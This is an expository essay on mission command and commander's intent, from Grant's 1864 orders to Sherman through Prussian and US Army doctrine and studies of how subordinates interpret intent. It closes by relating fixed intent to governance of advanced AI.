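# Fixed Intent and Adaptive Execution, from Mission Command to Shared Goals for Advanced AI

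## A fixed purpose with open routes

Some strategies fix a purpose and leave the route to whoever carries it out. In what armies call mission command, a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and they decide how. Companies do something similar with north-star goals, which are lasting, apply to the whole organization, and guide many separate decisions. In Paris in 2015, governments agreed on a limit to global warming and let each country write its own pledge. Some people who work on AI would now like to take the same approach to the transition to advanced AI. Each of these cases has an intent, which is a short statement of an effort's purpose and the conditions that would count as success. Usually, a principal sets the purpose and an agent acts on it, with better local knowledge and perhaps different interests.

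A letter from the American Civil War shows how little a principal may need to write. In March 1864 Ulysses S. Grant took command of all the Union armies, and William T. Sherman succeeded him in the West. Sherman's three armies, in and around Tennessee, faced Joseph E. Johnston's Confederate army at Dalton, Georgia. On 4 April Grant wrote to Sherman from Washington, in a letter that *Memoirs of General William T. Sherman* prints in full. Most of it describes what the other Union armies would do that spring: Nathaniel Banks would attack Mobile, Benjamin Butler would advance on Richmond along the James River, Franz Sigel would send columns against a Virginia railroad, and Grant would go after Robert E. Lee. Sherman's own task took one sentence. He was to move against Johnston's army, break it up, and get as far as he could into the enemy's country, damaging its war resources on the way. Grant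 added that he did not propose "to lay down for you a plan of campaign", but only to name the work he wanted done and let Sherman do it in his own way. Grant did ask to see Sherman's plan as early as possible.

Sherman telegraphed Grant on 9 April that the letter had just arrived and suited him exactly, and he sent his full reply the next day. John Schofield would march on Johnston's right with 12,000 men, George Thomas would go straight at him with 45,000, and James McPherson would swing wide through northern Alabama toward Rome, Georgia, with 30,000. If Johnston fell back behind the Chattahoochee River, Sherman would feint to the right, pass to the left and strike at Atlanta or its eastern communications. He chose not to plan much further ahead. He also promised to keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or Banks, which Grant's letter had not spelled out. Grant did not put that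 instruction in writing until 19 April. Sherman may have heard it from Grant when they traveled together in March, but he did not need the written order to act on it.

Sherman changed the plan when four of McPherson's divisions did not arrive in time. Two were still with Banks in Louisiana, and two were on furlough. That left McPherson with about 24,000 men, too few in Sherman's judgment to operate so far from the main body. Sherman brought him to Chattanooga instead and sent him toward the railroad near Resaca, 18 miles behind Johnston's position. Grant's sentence covered both the old route and the new one. The campaign opened on 5 May, the day Grant had set.

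### Between a detailed plan and pure adaptation

A detailed plan fixes both the end and the means. If Grant had written one, it would have named roads and the strength of each column, and the missing divisions would have forced Sherman either to wait for new orders or to carry out a march that no longer made sense. A commander who only adapts fixes neither, so he takes whatever opportunity appears and his purpose changes with it. Sherman had a tempting opportunity that spring, because Nathan Bedford Forrest's Confederate cavalry was raiding as far north as the Ohio River. An army with no settled purpose might have spent the season chasing him. Sherman wanted a detachment to deal with Forrest, but he told Grant that he would not let side issues draw him off.

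Under a fixed intent, the goal stays the same but the means can change. The boundaries between this approach and the two alternatives are blurry. *Of strategies, deliberate and emergent* (Mintzberg and Waters, 1985) places strategies on a continuum, from those carried out as planned to patterns that emerge from many separate actions without anyone planning them. One type in between is the "umbrella" strategy, in which leaders set broad boundaries and others choose what to do inside them. According to Oregon State University's *Intended and Realized Strategies*, a textbook chapter on business strategy, most companies combine design and emergence. Headquarters issues mission statements, performance targets and capital budgets, and unit managers have considerable freedom to adjust and experiment. But budgets and targets constrain the route a good deal, so an organization that issues them is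 setting more than the goal, even if it claims otherwise.

### The five working parts

The method needs a statement of intent, a way to convey it, limits on discretion, feedback, and someone who can correct or replace an agent. Grant's 1864 correspondence contains all five, though their quality varies.

The statement has to let an agent judge a move that nobody foresaw. Grant's sentence does this because its objective, Johnston's army, stays the same wherever the army goes. The sentence is less clear about when to stop. Military writers ask for an end state, meaning the conditions that should hold when the effort is over. "Break it up" roughly describes an end state, but "as far as you can" doesn't specify where the effort should end.

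Grant used conversations as well as letters to convey his intent to Sherman. In his official report, an appendix to *The Memoirs of General Ulysses S. Grant*, he explained that he gave Sherman no more specific written instructions because they had talked the campaign over and he was satisfied that Sherman understood it. With his second letter he also sent a staff officer, Colonel Comstock, who could spend a day with Sherman and fill in what the letters left out. For anyone imitating Grant's approach, these conversations matter more than the brevity of his order.

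Discretion is the range of choices left to whoever carries out the intent, and Grant limited it. Every commander except Banks had to wait for Grant's word before moving, because the armies had to strike at the same time to stop the Confederates from shifting troops between fronts. Sherman wanted this limit himself. In another letter from that period, he wrote that he now knew "the results aimed at" and asked only for notice of the timing, so that action would be simultaneous across the whole theater of war. Such a limit exists because one agent's free choice can spoil another's, and it does not imply distrust.

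Grant got feedback through reports and plans. He asked Sherman to send his plan of operations and Butler to send copies of all the orders he issued. Such feedback gives the principal a chance to catch a misreading before it does harm, and to learn if the purpose itself needs to change.

The harsh part of this approach is correction. After Sigel lost the battle of New Market on 15 May, Grant found his operations unsatisfactory and asked for his removal. By 20 May, Grant was sending instructions meant for Sigel's successor, David Hunter.

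### The case for delegating, and the standing weakness

One claim supporting the method is that people on the spot know more than headquarters. In a letter to Sigel, also of 4 April, Grant admitted that he had chosen a route through Covington on limited information about the country, and wrote that he insisted "only upon the work to be done". He told Banks that he favored Pascagoula as a base for the attack on Mobile, but that Banks, with his long service on the Gulf, would know best.

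The other claim is that plans go out of date. The U.S. Army's doctrine manual *Mission Command* (2019) reproduces the classic statement of this by Helmuth von Moltke, the nineteenth-century chief of the Prussian general staff, that no plan of operations extends with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. The two claims are independent. A plan can go out of date even if its author knew everything on the day of writing, as McPherson's missing divisions showed, and a local commander can know the roads better than headquarters even when nothing changes. Where neither claim holds, delegation gains little and still makes coordination harder.

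However well an order is worded, the agent may still misread its purpose, lack the skill to serve it, or not share it. Grant gave Butler an order much like Sherman's, though somewhat more detailed. Butler's objective was Richmond, and he was to cooperate with the Army of the Potomac, but Grant left "all the minor details" of the advance to him. By mid-May the Confederates had driven Butler back behind his own fortifications between two rivers, where, as Grant put it, his army was as completely shut off from Richmond as if it had been in a tightly corked bottle. Grant thought that the delays of those days had kept the Union from surprising and capturing both Richmond and Petersburg. Though he was general-in-chief, Grant had to ask the Secretary of War to remove Butler, and he did not do so until 4 January 1865, more than seven months after Butler's army was shut in. The reason he gave was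 that the service lacked confidence in Butler's military ability.

One spring of one war proves little about the method. Sherman started with nearly 99,000 men and Butler with about 33,000, and they faced different opponents on different ground. Still, the difference in how Grant conveyed his intent to them may have mattered. Grant had discussed the campaign at length with Sherman, whom he thought he knew well. He writes in his memoirs that he first met Butler that spring, on the same visit when he gave him his instructions.

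Grant and Sherman did not fully agree on the intent. Grant later listed Johnston's army and Atlanta as Sherman's objectives. Sherman insisted that the objective was Johnston's army, "go where it might", and not any city. The letter of 4 April does not mention Atlanta. The disagreement was harmless as long as the army stood between Sherman and Atlanta, since pursuing the army meant approaching the city. It would matter once the army and the city were apart. Reinterpretation, a change in what people take a stated purpose to require, can happen without bad faith or a change of wording. Often a situation that the original wording did not address is enough to cause it.

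Diverging interests are a separate problem, because an agent can understand the purpose perfectly and want something else. Sherman could not advance without supplies, and his master of transportation had about 60 working locomotives when he needed at least 100, so Sherman kept every train that reached Nashville from Louisville. James Guthrie, president of the Louisville & Nashville Railroad, protested that this would ruin his ability to deliver stores. Sherman had no command over him, so he explained the situation, appealed to Guthrie's patriotism and suggested that he treat other companies' trains the same way, which Guthrie did. Sherman later credited the success of his campaigns to this as much as to any other single fact. Guthrie put the common purpose ahead of his company, though he was under some pressure because Sherman already had the locomotives.

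### Why the method appeals to people who plan for advanced AI

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. A theory of victory is an account of what success would be and why a given course of action should achieve it.

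Convergence Analysis, a research group that has argued for theories of victory in AI governance, says such a theory should work across many scenarios, such as fast or slow progress and easy or hard technical safety. The group expects the result to be a set of conditionals, much like Sherman's reply to Grant. Unlike in Sherman's reply, the final arrangement may vary too. In one scenario the world might halt AI development beyond some threshold, and in another it might let defensive uses outpace offensive ones. The broader aim, to make the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI negligible and keep it so, stays constant. On this view, any fixed intent would be that aim.

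People disagree deeply about the route to that purpose. In *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues distinguish nine strategic visions, which differ over how far governments should be involved, how centralized development should be and what the balance between great powers will look like. Better cybersecurity at AI developers is desirable in almost all of them, but a longer American lead over China looks less valuable in visions that try to preserve an international balance of power. Anyone who fixes the whole route now therefore has to bet on one of these visions.

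Speed makes the bet worse. METR, a research group in Berkeley, rates AI models by how long their hardest feasible software tasks would take a human programmer. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports about 3 hours for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released the following February. The error range on the second figure runs from 5 to 66 hours. In a later investigation inside Anthropic, which the newsletter writer Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the building of their successors.)

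Naam disputes this picture in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google, he argues that performance on real work is far below what such benchmarks suggest and is growing more slowly. He may be right about real work, but a detailed plan would have to assume some pace of progress, and informed people disagree even about the current one.

The last attraction of a shared purpose is political, since it requires less agreement than a shared plan. Agreement is hard to get because several frontier developers compete with one another, more than one state has a stake, and no single body can give them all orders. This explains the interest in a minimal intent, which fixes only what actors who disagree about most other things could still accept.

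But the missing authority also creates a problem. Grant could write the order, read the plan that came back and ask the Secretary of War for a new general. Rival companies and states have nobody in Grant's position, so an intent for advanced AI would start with no one to correct or replace an agent, and perhaps with poor feedback as well. The record of armies, companies and governments is useful here mainly because it may show which of the method's five parts can be missing before it fails.

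## How a military order states purpose and leaves method open

Grant had no formal doctrine to follow when he wrote to Sherman in 1864, because the U.S. Army published none until 1905. By then the Army had borrowed much of its method from Prussia, a process Sherman had helped to start.

### From Prussia to Fort Leavenworth

After Napoleon defeated the Prussian army at Jena in 1806, reformers led by Gerhard von Scharnhorst began rebuilding it. The U.S. Army manual *Mission Command* traces the German practice of Auftragstaktik (literally "mission tactics") to those reforms. The manual's history is careless, though. It dates Jena to 1809, calls the war of 1870 the "Franco-Russian War", and lists Moltke, who was a small child at the time of Jena, beside Scharnhorst as a reformer.

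*Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, a history from the Australian Army's research centre, finds no direct line from Scharnhorst to Auftragstaktik. It begins its account in 1858, when Prince William became regent of Prussia and chose Albrecht von Roon to reorganize the army. A cabinet order of 16 December that year told generals to oppose "premature intervention by superiors" because it kept officers from learning to act for themselves. Breech-loading rifles also made the battlefield too deadly for massed columns, so more depended on the judgment of junior officers. Historians disagree about how sharp the break was. Schuurman (2019), in *A Game of Contexts*, sees substantial changes in these years but cites Dierk Walter, who argues against a rupture around 1859–60.

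In the wars of 1864, 1866 and 1870–71, young Prussian officers more than once made up for their superiors' mistakes. But some commanders still suppressed initiative, and others had to urge their subordinates to show it. August von Goeben, for example, wrote on the eve of the battle of Gravelotte in August 1870 that he kept telling his generals to act independently.

Officers known as the "normal-tacticians" wanted to narrow this freedom. They thought that infantry attacks had become too complicated for each officer to improvise, and that only uniform drill would concentrate enough men and fire in one place. The field manual of 1888 rejected their view, although the word Auftragstaktik did not appear in print until the following decade and the dispute lasted until new drill regulations in 1906. Part of their worry proved justified. By the Second World War, senior German officers sometimes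 pursued operations of their own choosing and claimed to be following orders "to destroy the enemy", a purpose so broad that it ruled out almost nothing.

Prussian officers practiced this kind of judgment in war games. In Schuurman's account, an umpire gave each team a general situation, a list of its forces and a mission, and the team wrote its own orders. In 1876 Julius von Verdy du Vernois dropped the dice and casualty tables. The umpire now decided each outcome himself and had to explain his reasons afterwards.

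Patterson's 1995 monograph *Commander's Intent* traces how the idea spread from Germany to the US Army. Sherman, by then head of the army, visited Europe in 1871–72 and thought the German system worth studying but not worth copying whole. Eben Swift, an instructor at Fort Leavenworth, adapted a German writer's format into the five-paragraph order that the army still uses. The Field Service Regulations of 1905 titled the second paragraph "Intentions of the Commanding Officer". For cases where the situation might change before an order arrived, they advised a letter of guidance that would stress the object and "leave open the means to be employed". But in 1906 Swift wrote that, of those below the commander, only his staff needed to know what he intended to do later, a view that modern doctrine has reversed.

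The reversal took a long time to settle. Patterson found that American officers had been arguing over the definition of commander's intent since 1982 and still had no standard one. The Army's 2012 doctrine then used "mission command" to mean a philosophy, a staff function and a system. The 2019 manual brought back "command and control" as the general term and kept "mission command" for one approach to it.

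The 2019 edition appears to be still in force. In March 2026, the USAREUR-AF Operational Data Team (2026), from the Army's command for Europe and Africa, compiled an unofficial list in which the most recently updated manual of the series is the March 2025 one on operations. *Disrupt, Strike, Assault and Endure* (Peck, 2026) describes a new 46-page Army guide to fighting, but that is a separate document. Some of the 2019 edition's vocabulary is dated, because it ties mission command to "unified land operations", an operational concept the Army has since replaced with "multidomain operations".

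### The parts of an order

A mission order has the same five paragraphs as any other order: situation, mission, execution, sustainment, and command and signal. It differs in that it emphasizes results and leaves out instructions on how to achieve them.

Commander's intent is the part of an order that subordinates must still be able to follow when the rest no longer works. It usually consists of a purpose, key tasks and an end state. The purpose explains why the operation matters to the larger force, beyond the reason for the unit's own task. Key tasks are things the force as a whole must do, such as controlling a piece of ground, and each includes a reason so that a subordinate can tell when a substitute would work as well. The end state describes how the commander's own troops should stand in relation to the enemy, the terrain and local civilians.

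The commander assigns tasks to particular units in support of the intent and gives them the troops, materiel, information and time they need. Army doctrine counts providing these resources as part of delegating, since a subordinate who is free to choose a method but has no trucks has little real choice. Finally, the commander gives only the coordinating instructions needed to keep units from interfering with one another.

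The Army also sets some tests for drafting the intent:

- It should run to a brief paragraph at most.
- The commander should write it personally and, where possible, deliver it face to face, so that people can ask what he means.
- Soldiers two echelons (levels of command) down should be able to remember it without the order in hand.
- It should nest within the intent of the commander two levels up. A battalion's intent, for example, has to serve the division's as well as the brigade's.

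William Slim, the British field marshal who fought the Japanese in Burma, said that others wrote the dozens of operation orders issued in his name, but he drafted the intention himself. A statement of intention can pass all the sensible tests and still mean different things to different readers, so commanders need other methods to find out whether subordinates have understood it.

### Seven principles

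The Army lists seven conditions for mission command: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. They depend on one another, and a commander can write down only two of them, the intent and the mission orders.

Competence comes first because everything else depends on it. A commander judges how well subordinates can do their jobs and delegates accordingly. Commanders and subordinates also have to trust each other. Subordinates act on their own more readily if they expect their commander to support them when a reasonable decision turns out badly, and a commander gives more authority to people whose judgment has been sound before. Neighboring commanders have to trust one another too, so that when one departs from the plan, the others can adjust without waiting for headquarters to work out the details.

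Shared understanding means having a common picture of the situation, the purpose and the problem, even if people favor different solutions. Common schooling and professional language provide a minimum level of it, so units that have never met can work together at short notice. The Army warns that shared understanding fades, so commanders have to keep talking.

Disciplined initiative is a duty to follow the plan while it fits the situation and to act on the intent once the plan no longer fits. Risk acceptance makes that duty tolerable. A commander who wants initiative must tolerate honest mistakes, especially in training, where they do little harm. The Army distinguishes accepting risk from gambling, by which it means staking the force without reasonable information about the likely result.

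These habits are hard to create by publishing a manual. War Room, an online journal of the Army War College, asked whether the 2019 revision could satisfy the doctrine's critics when distrust and a bureaucratic fear of risk hinder mission command at home bases.

### When to depart from orders

Friedrich Karl, a Prussian prince and corps commander, told a story about a general who reprimanded a staff officer for calmly carrying out an order. The general told him that the king had made him a staff officer so that he would know when to disobey.

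The modern rule is more precise. A subordinate may find that the orders no longer fit because the enemy has done something unexpected, or because a new threat or a much better opportunity has come up. He then asks whether the benefit of acting outweighs the risk of desynchronizing the whole operation, and whether the act will further the higher commander's intent. He asks both because an act can further that intent and still wreck a neighboring unit's attack.

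If the subordinate has time, he reports the new situation and recommends a course of action, so that his commander can weigh the effect on everyone else. If he can't reach the commander, or the opportunity will not last, he must depart from his orders. When he is unsure whether to call or act, he should act, provided that he stays within the commander's intent. Even in calmer moments, the Army prefers subordinates to report what they intend to do and then do it unless the commander forbids it.

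The question about desynchronizing is the harder of the two for a captain out of contact. He can judge from his own position whether an act serves the purpose, but the harm to other units depends on events he cannot see. Doctrine still favors action. The Army's field regulations of 1941 warned that inaction would bring heavier censure than an error of judgment, and the Prussians had also treated inaction as the worse fault.

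The manual's main example is the airborne landing in Sicily in July 1943. Winds of up to 40 knots scattered some 3,400 American paratroopers far from their drop zones. Their purpose was to form a buffer in front of an amphibious landing. Small groups attacked whatever enemy positions they found, cut communication lines and set up roadblocks, and German reports overestimated their numbers by as much as a factor of ten. The manual credits a popular military website for this account, so the details deserve some caution. Knowing the purpose was useful because the men could harass the enemy behind the beaches from almost anywhere they landed, whereas they could have followed an order to hold a particular crossroads only if they had landed near it.

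### How tightly to hold

The Army gives units much more freedom in some operations than in others. It recommends loose control in a pursuit, because units do not depend closely on one another and opportunities vanish quickly. It recommends tight control for an air assault, for breaching an obstacle with several kinds of troops, and for a "wet gap crossing", which moves a force over a river or other water. In these operations, a unit that arrives early or late can ruin everyone's timing. The level of control can also change within one operation. The flight and landing of an air assault need exact timing, while the ground fighting afterwards needs much less.

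Other considerations include how well trained and cohesive the troops are, how much the commander trusts them, how serious the risk is, and how clear the legal and ethical position is. The approach also varies by service. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force doctrine realigns to create a more lethal resilient force* describes that service's approach as centralized command, distributed control and decentralized execution. Andrew Hill and Heath Niemi, quoted in War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, argue that mission command is only one way of deciding how much control to keep, and sometimes the wrong one.

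However loosely a commander controls his subordinates, he alone is responsible for what they do with the authority he delegates, and they answer to him for how they use it. He therefore continues to supervise them and specifies in advance which decisions only he may make. The Army also expects the higher commander to reduce risk, including ethical risk, as far as possible before passing a task down. But Moltke warned that a commander who keeps intervening takes over work that belongs to others and soon has more than he can do.

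### A worked order

In this invented example, a battalion commander has three companies and must get a supply convoy across a river.

> The town of Orsa will run out of food on Friday night. The division is sending 60 supply trucks, and our purpose is to get them across the River Venn on Thursday so that they reach the town in time. We must hold a crossing that can carry loaded trucks, so that the convoy does not have to turn back, and keep enemy fire off it, so that the trucks can cross without stopping. At the end, all 60 trucks are on the east bank, we hold both ends of the crossing, and the enemy cannot fire on it. Company A will seize the bridge at Harl, Company B will clear the hill above its western end, and Company C will escort the convoy to the river. One artillery battery supports us. The engineers have one temporary bridge, which takes six hours to build, and I alone will decide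 where it goes. Nobody crosses the river before 0600 on Thursday, because our artillery will shell the east bank until then.

The order's opening paragraph gives the intent, starting with the division's purpose. A platoon leader could remember it as "get the trucks across on Thursday".

At 0430 on Thursday the enemy blows up the bridge at Harl. Company A's captain has no working radio, and a runner would need 40 minutes to reach the battalion commander. Scouts report an apparently unguarded stone bridge at a mill three kilometers upstream.

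Given the intent, the captain should try the mill, because seizing the bridge at Harl no longer achieves anything and the battalion still needs a crossing that can carry loaded trucks. He can start moving without waiting for a reply, but he first sends the runner to tell his commander what he is going to do, so the commander has a chance to stop him.

He still has to consider how leaving would affect the other companies. Company C is bringing 60 trucks to a bridge that no longer exists, and Company B is fighting for a hill that protects only Harl. If he simply leaves, he makes both problems worse. He can reduce the damage by sending messengers to both companies and leaving a platoon at Harl to redirect the convoy. When he reaches the mill, he has to stop at the western end until 0600, even if the far side looks empty. He can't work out from the purpose where the shells will fall, so the order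 needed a separate instruction about it.

The order leaves other matters open. The captain does not know if the mill bridge can bear a loaded truck, though the wording of the key task requires him to find out. If it can't, he may recommend a site for the temporary bridge, but the commander has reserved that decision. The temporary bridge would take six hours to build, which might delay the crossing until evening or later. The order specifies Thursday because Orsa has food until Friday night, so a somewhat late crossing may still be useful. The intent also does not specify how many casualties the crossing is worth. If an enemy machine gun opens fire from a mill where a family is sheltering, the captain has to rely on the law of war and the rules of engagement to determine how he may respond.

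If the whole intent had been "hold the bridge at Harl", he might have stayed to guard the rubble. If it had been only "relieve Orsa", he could have justified marching his company to the town without any food.

Suppose instead that Orsa surrenders before dawn. The companies could still carry out every task in the order, but would have no reason to. A captain who learned of the surrender could halt, protect his men and report. He could not work out a new purpose from the old one, so he would have to wait for the division to set one.

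## Whether subordinates understand and follow the intent

The captain at Harl understands his order as intended, but he is an invented example. Lawrence Shattuck's *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence* (2000) reports how well real officers did this. Shattuck, a lieutenant colonel who taught at West Point, worked with four active-duty US battalions: two armor, one mechanized infantry and one ground cavalry squadron.

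Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend a sector and prepare to counterattack. The commander and his staff had a week to write a battalion order with a statement of intent. His four company commanders then had a week to write their own orders, which they briefed back to him. They believed the exercise was only practice in writing orders.

Each battalion then faced two unexpected situations. In one, something blocked the companies from completing their missions, though they could still serve the battalion's larger objectives. In the other, the companies had completed their missions easily and had to decide what to do next. The intent statement had enough information to guide a response in both situations. Each battalion commander said what he expected his company commanders to do, the company commanders said what they would do, and he judged their responses against his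 expectations.

Sixteen company commanders each faced two situations, for a total of 32 episodes. The battalion commanders found a match in 17, or 53 percent, but Shattuck thought this might be too generous. In three of the 17, the company commander had misread the information and reached the right answer by accident. In three more, the battalion commander accepted an answer substantially different from his own because the company commander was "thinking along the right lines". Excluding those six leaves 11 matches, or 34 percent.

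The officers who matched began by working out where friendly and enemy forces stood. They referred to the intent statement and to the procedures in the battalion order, and they recognized that they had to coordinate with neighboring units before acting. Those who did not match generally did not refer to the intent statement. One wanted to move his company when there was no time, so the enemy would have hit its flank on the way. A few would not act without more information. Others kept to their assigned mission after an event on an adjacent part of the battlefield had put the larger goal at risk. In some cases the two commanders disagreed even on the meaning of a standard term such as "delay".

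The company commanders had worked for their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months, and Shattuck found no sign that the longer-serving ones matched more often. With only sixteen officers, he could have missed a modest effect. Still, the result does not support the idea that people come to understand each other's intent just by working together.

The overall rate is also uncertain. A 95 percent interval around the 53 percent would run from roughly 36 to 69 percent even if the 32 episodes were independent, which they were not. All the officers belonged to one army, and they responded to situation reports in an exercise on base, without the sights and radio traffic that might have helped them in the field. In other ways the exercise was easier than war, because nobody was tired or under fire, everyone had a week to prepare, and the company commanders had already explained their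 plans to the superior whose intent they were supposed to know.

### What counts as a match

Keith Stewart, a Canadian defense scientist, objects in *Mission Command: Problem Bounding or Problem Solving?* (2009) that Shattuck may have measured the wrong thing. He points out that the battalion commanders seem to have compared each response with their own preferred course of action instead of asking whether it fell within their intent. If an intent marks the boundary of acceptable solutions, a captain can choose a route his commander never considered and still be right, yet Shattuck's test would count him as wrong.

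On Stewart's view, the three answers along "the right lines" look like successes. Counting them raises the total to 14 of 32. Some of the 15 outright mismatches may have been acceptable too, but not all of them, since the officer who would have exposed his flank was not pursuing a creative alternative. Stewart acknowledges that commanders also have a reason to want answers close to their own, because units coordinate more easily when each can predict what the others will do. But subordinates may then stop looking for better solutions.

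Stewart suspects that the US Army leans toward expecting one particular answer. He draws on work by the psychologist Gary Klein, who examined 35 intent statements that American brigades and battalions wrote during field exercises. Only eight gave any higher-level goals, although officers are supposed to understand the plan two levels up. More than a third of the statements' content described the plan, which the order already set out elsewhere. Klein thought the exercises themselves might explain the missing goals, since no division or corps took part.

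A survey by A. D. Firth, which Stewart also cites, suggests the same thing. Firth asked 30 British and 30 American army officers whether their task, its purpose or the higher commander's intent mattered most to them as commanders. Over 80 percent of the British chose the intent and none chose the task. Among the Americans, 40 percent chose the intent and about 30 percent chose the task. But the two groups may have understood "intent" differently, so the gap is hard to interpret.

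Shattuck's full article in Military Review (2000) includes an example of a poorly written intent statement. An American brigade commander at a training center took pride in his intent statements, but most of this one told each unit what to do. When a battalion commander later asked him to clarify a mission, he replied with some frustration, "Take care of this", and added that if the battalion got it wrong, another task force would not be able to get through. This reply gave the battalion commander a reason for his task, and Shattuck thought it was arguably the clearer statement of intent.

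### Later experiments

In *A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent*, Winner, Freeman and colleagues (2007) varied the wording of the intent in a simulated law enforcement task and had people rank possible courses of action. When the mission changed unexpectedly, leaders and subordinates agreed more if the intent statement had given the values for setting priorities, and less if it had named preferred actions. This makes sense because a list of preferred actions is of little help once none of them fits, whereas someone who knows that speed matters more than secrecy can rank options that nobody foresaw. Comparing rankings also captures near agreement, so it partly avoids Stewart's objection to Shattuck.

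*Commander's intent and distributed collaborating teams* (Hayne, Troup and Li, 2013) compared two intent statements in a computer game. Teams whose statement expressed the goal authoritatively did significantly better on measures of how they worked together, though this is weaker evidence than a better result in the game would be.

*Battle Command Teams' Workload*, a report on a military command experiment, found a less encouraging result. Objective measures showed that team members' pictures of the situation agreed poorly and did not converge during the experiment, while more subjective measures made agreement look better. Agreement was highest at the command level with the least experience. The researchers could not tell whether doctrine, training, organization or the command tools caused the poor agreement. The difference between the two kinds of measure suggests that commanders who check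 understanding by asking if everyone has understood may overestimate it.

### Back-briefs, rehearsals and Bungay's gaps

Armies use the back-brief to catch such misunderstandings. After receiving an order, the subordinate tells the commander what he thinks it requires and how he will carry it out. Chief Executive's *I Don’t Know What I’ve Said Until You Tell Me* gives an American officer's account of preparing an operation in Iraq. The officer wanted several ways to confirm that his team shared his understanding, partly because he was working with Iraqi forces as well as his own soldiers.

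An ordinary back-brief covers the plan, though, and Shattuck's company commanders had already given one. Their trouble began when events no longer matched the plan. Shattuck points out that by the time subordinates need the intent, the situation in which the commander wrote it has changed. Army schools taught officers to write intent statements but offered almost no practice in interpreting them.

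Shattuck therefore proposed adding surprises to the back-brief. The unit's second-in-command writes three to five situations in which the plan has failed, or succeeded unexpectedly, while the intent still holds. The commander reasons aloud on videotape about what he would expect from each subordinate. The subordinates do the same separately, and then everyone watches the tapes together. Comparing the reasoning matters as much as comparing the decisions, because a subordinate's decision can match the commander's by luck, as three did in his study.

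Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani (2014), in *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion*, tested a simpler version with 166 soldiers in 49 teams. A leader described a situation, changed it with a series of "what if" questions, and discussed the answers for 45 to 75 minutes. Afterwards, subordinates' questionnaire answers were significantly closer to their leader's, and 70 percent of participants said they had learned something about the leader's intent. But the study had no comparison group, and the soldiers answered the second questionnaire right after the discussion. It cannot show how long the improvement lasts or whether it affects decisions in the field. In earlier interviews, the researchers had noticed that many commanders asked one "what if" after another without discussing why an answer was right or wrong.

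In *Initiative and Intent*, a 1997 Army monograph, Ryan says that rehearsals, shared training and informal conversation let a commander explain what he would want in a given situation. Standard drills also teach people what to expect of one another. But Ryan cites the military writer S. L. A. Marshall, who argued that armies in a full-scale war replace their soldiers too often for drilled habits to form.

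Stephen Bungay has applied the Prussian approach to business. *How to Make the Most of Your Company's Strategy* (Bungay, 2011) addresses how companies can turn top management's aspirations into action. He identifies three gaps between plans, actions and outcomes. The knowledge gap is between what managers would like to know and what they do know. The alignment gap is between what they want people to do and what people do. The effects gap is between what they expect those actions to achieve and what happens.

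Managers tend to respond to each gap with more detail. O'Reilly's *Strategic Gaps* describes organizations that respond to the knowledge gap by supplying and demanding more information. Bungay recommends the opposite, which strategy+business' *Closing Implementation Gaps* summarizes as "directed opportunism". Under this approach, leaders plan in no more detail than their circumstances allow, state the broad intent as clearly as they can, let each level work out how to serve it, and allow people to adjust as results come in. The back-brief addresses the alignment gap. It can reveal that two officers mean different things by "delay", but not where the enemy is. Bungay's scheme helps sort failures by cause, but it does not by itself show that companies that follow his advice do better.

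### Initiative in war

During Israel's Sinai campaign of 1956, a case Shattuck takes from the historian Martin van Creveld, Moshe Dayan gave his commanders a purpose and little else. By his own account, he could point a commander to the Suez Canal on a map, name his axis of advance, and tell him to arrive within 48 hours, keep reporting his progress, and not ask for more men, arms or vehicles during the fighting. On one occasion a brigade watched while two others fought to capture an objective. Dayan later wrote that, with so much improvisation and no strong central control, "our capacity for misadventure" was limitless. His commanders knew where they were going but had too few instructions about working with one another, and Dayan had given up nearly all his means of intervening.

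Douglas MacArthur had both a success and a failure in Korea in 1950. He landed troops at Inchon, far behind the front, despite doubts among senior officers in Washington. According to War on the Rocks, the operation destroyed the invading North Korean army, which served the purpose of repelling the invasion. That autumn he advanced toward China. Washington had told him to keep non-Korean ground troops away from the border, but he lifted the restriction on his own judgment. China intervened in force and soundly defeated the United Nations forces, causing the longest retreat in American military history.

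MacArthur could argue both times that he was pursuing victory. But in the autumn his government also wanted to avoid a war with China, and he treated the restriction on troops near the border, which protected that aim, as a detail of method. Subordinates are more likely to make this mistake when a commander doesn't explain what a limit protects, though MacArthur had enough reason to know what this one was for.

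*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* reports that Ukrainian and foreign observers credited mission command for Ukraine's tactical superiority, especially in the early months of the Russian invasion. They contrasted it with Russia's rigid, centralized "Detailed Command". This explanation is plausible, but the effect of mission command is hard to isolate because the Ukrainians were also defending familiar ground and Russia had planned for a much easier invasion than it got. Even if mission command explains the opening months, it may not explain the years of attrition that followed.

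According to the same article, the NATO and Russian systems differ in how much the headquarters decides besides the intent. NATO describes mission command as centralized intent with decentralized execution, but even Russian commanders leave execution to their subordinates, since a headquarters cannot do the fighting itself.

### Doctrine and practice

American generals have admitted that their army often decides too much for subordinates. In 2019 Stephen Townsend, then head of the Army's Training and Doctrine Command, said that many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere". The U.S. Army published his remark along with one from Mark Milley, the chief of staff, who said that the Army preached mission command but didn't necessarily practice it day to day. Townsend told Army Times, in *How changes to mission command will mean soldiers taking risks* (2019), that the problem was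 worst in small-unit training and on home bases, where he saw "too much top down direction". According to Inside Defense, he also said that an "alarming number" of people in uniform doubted that the Army consistently followed its own principles.

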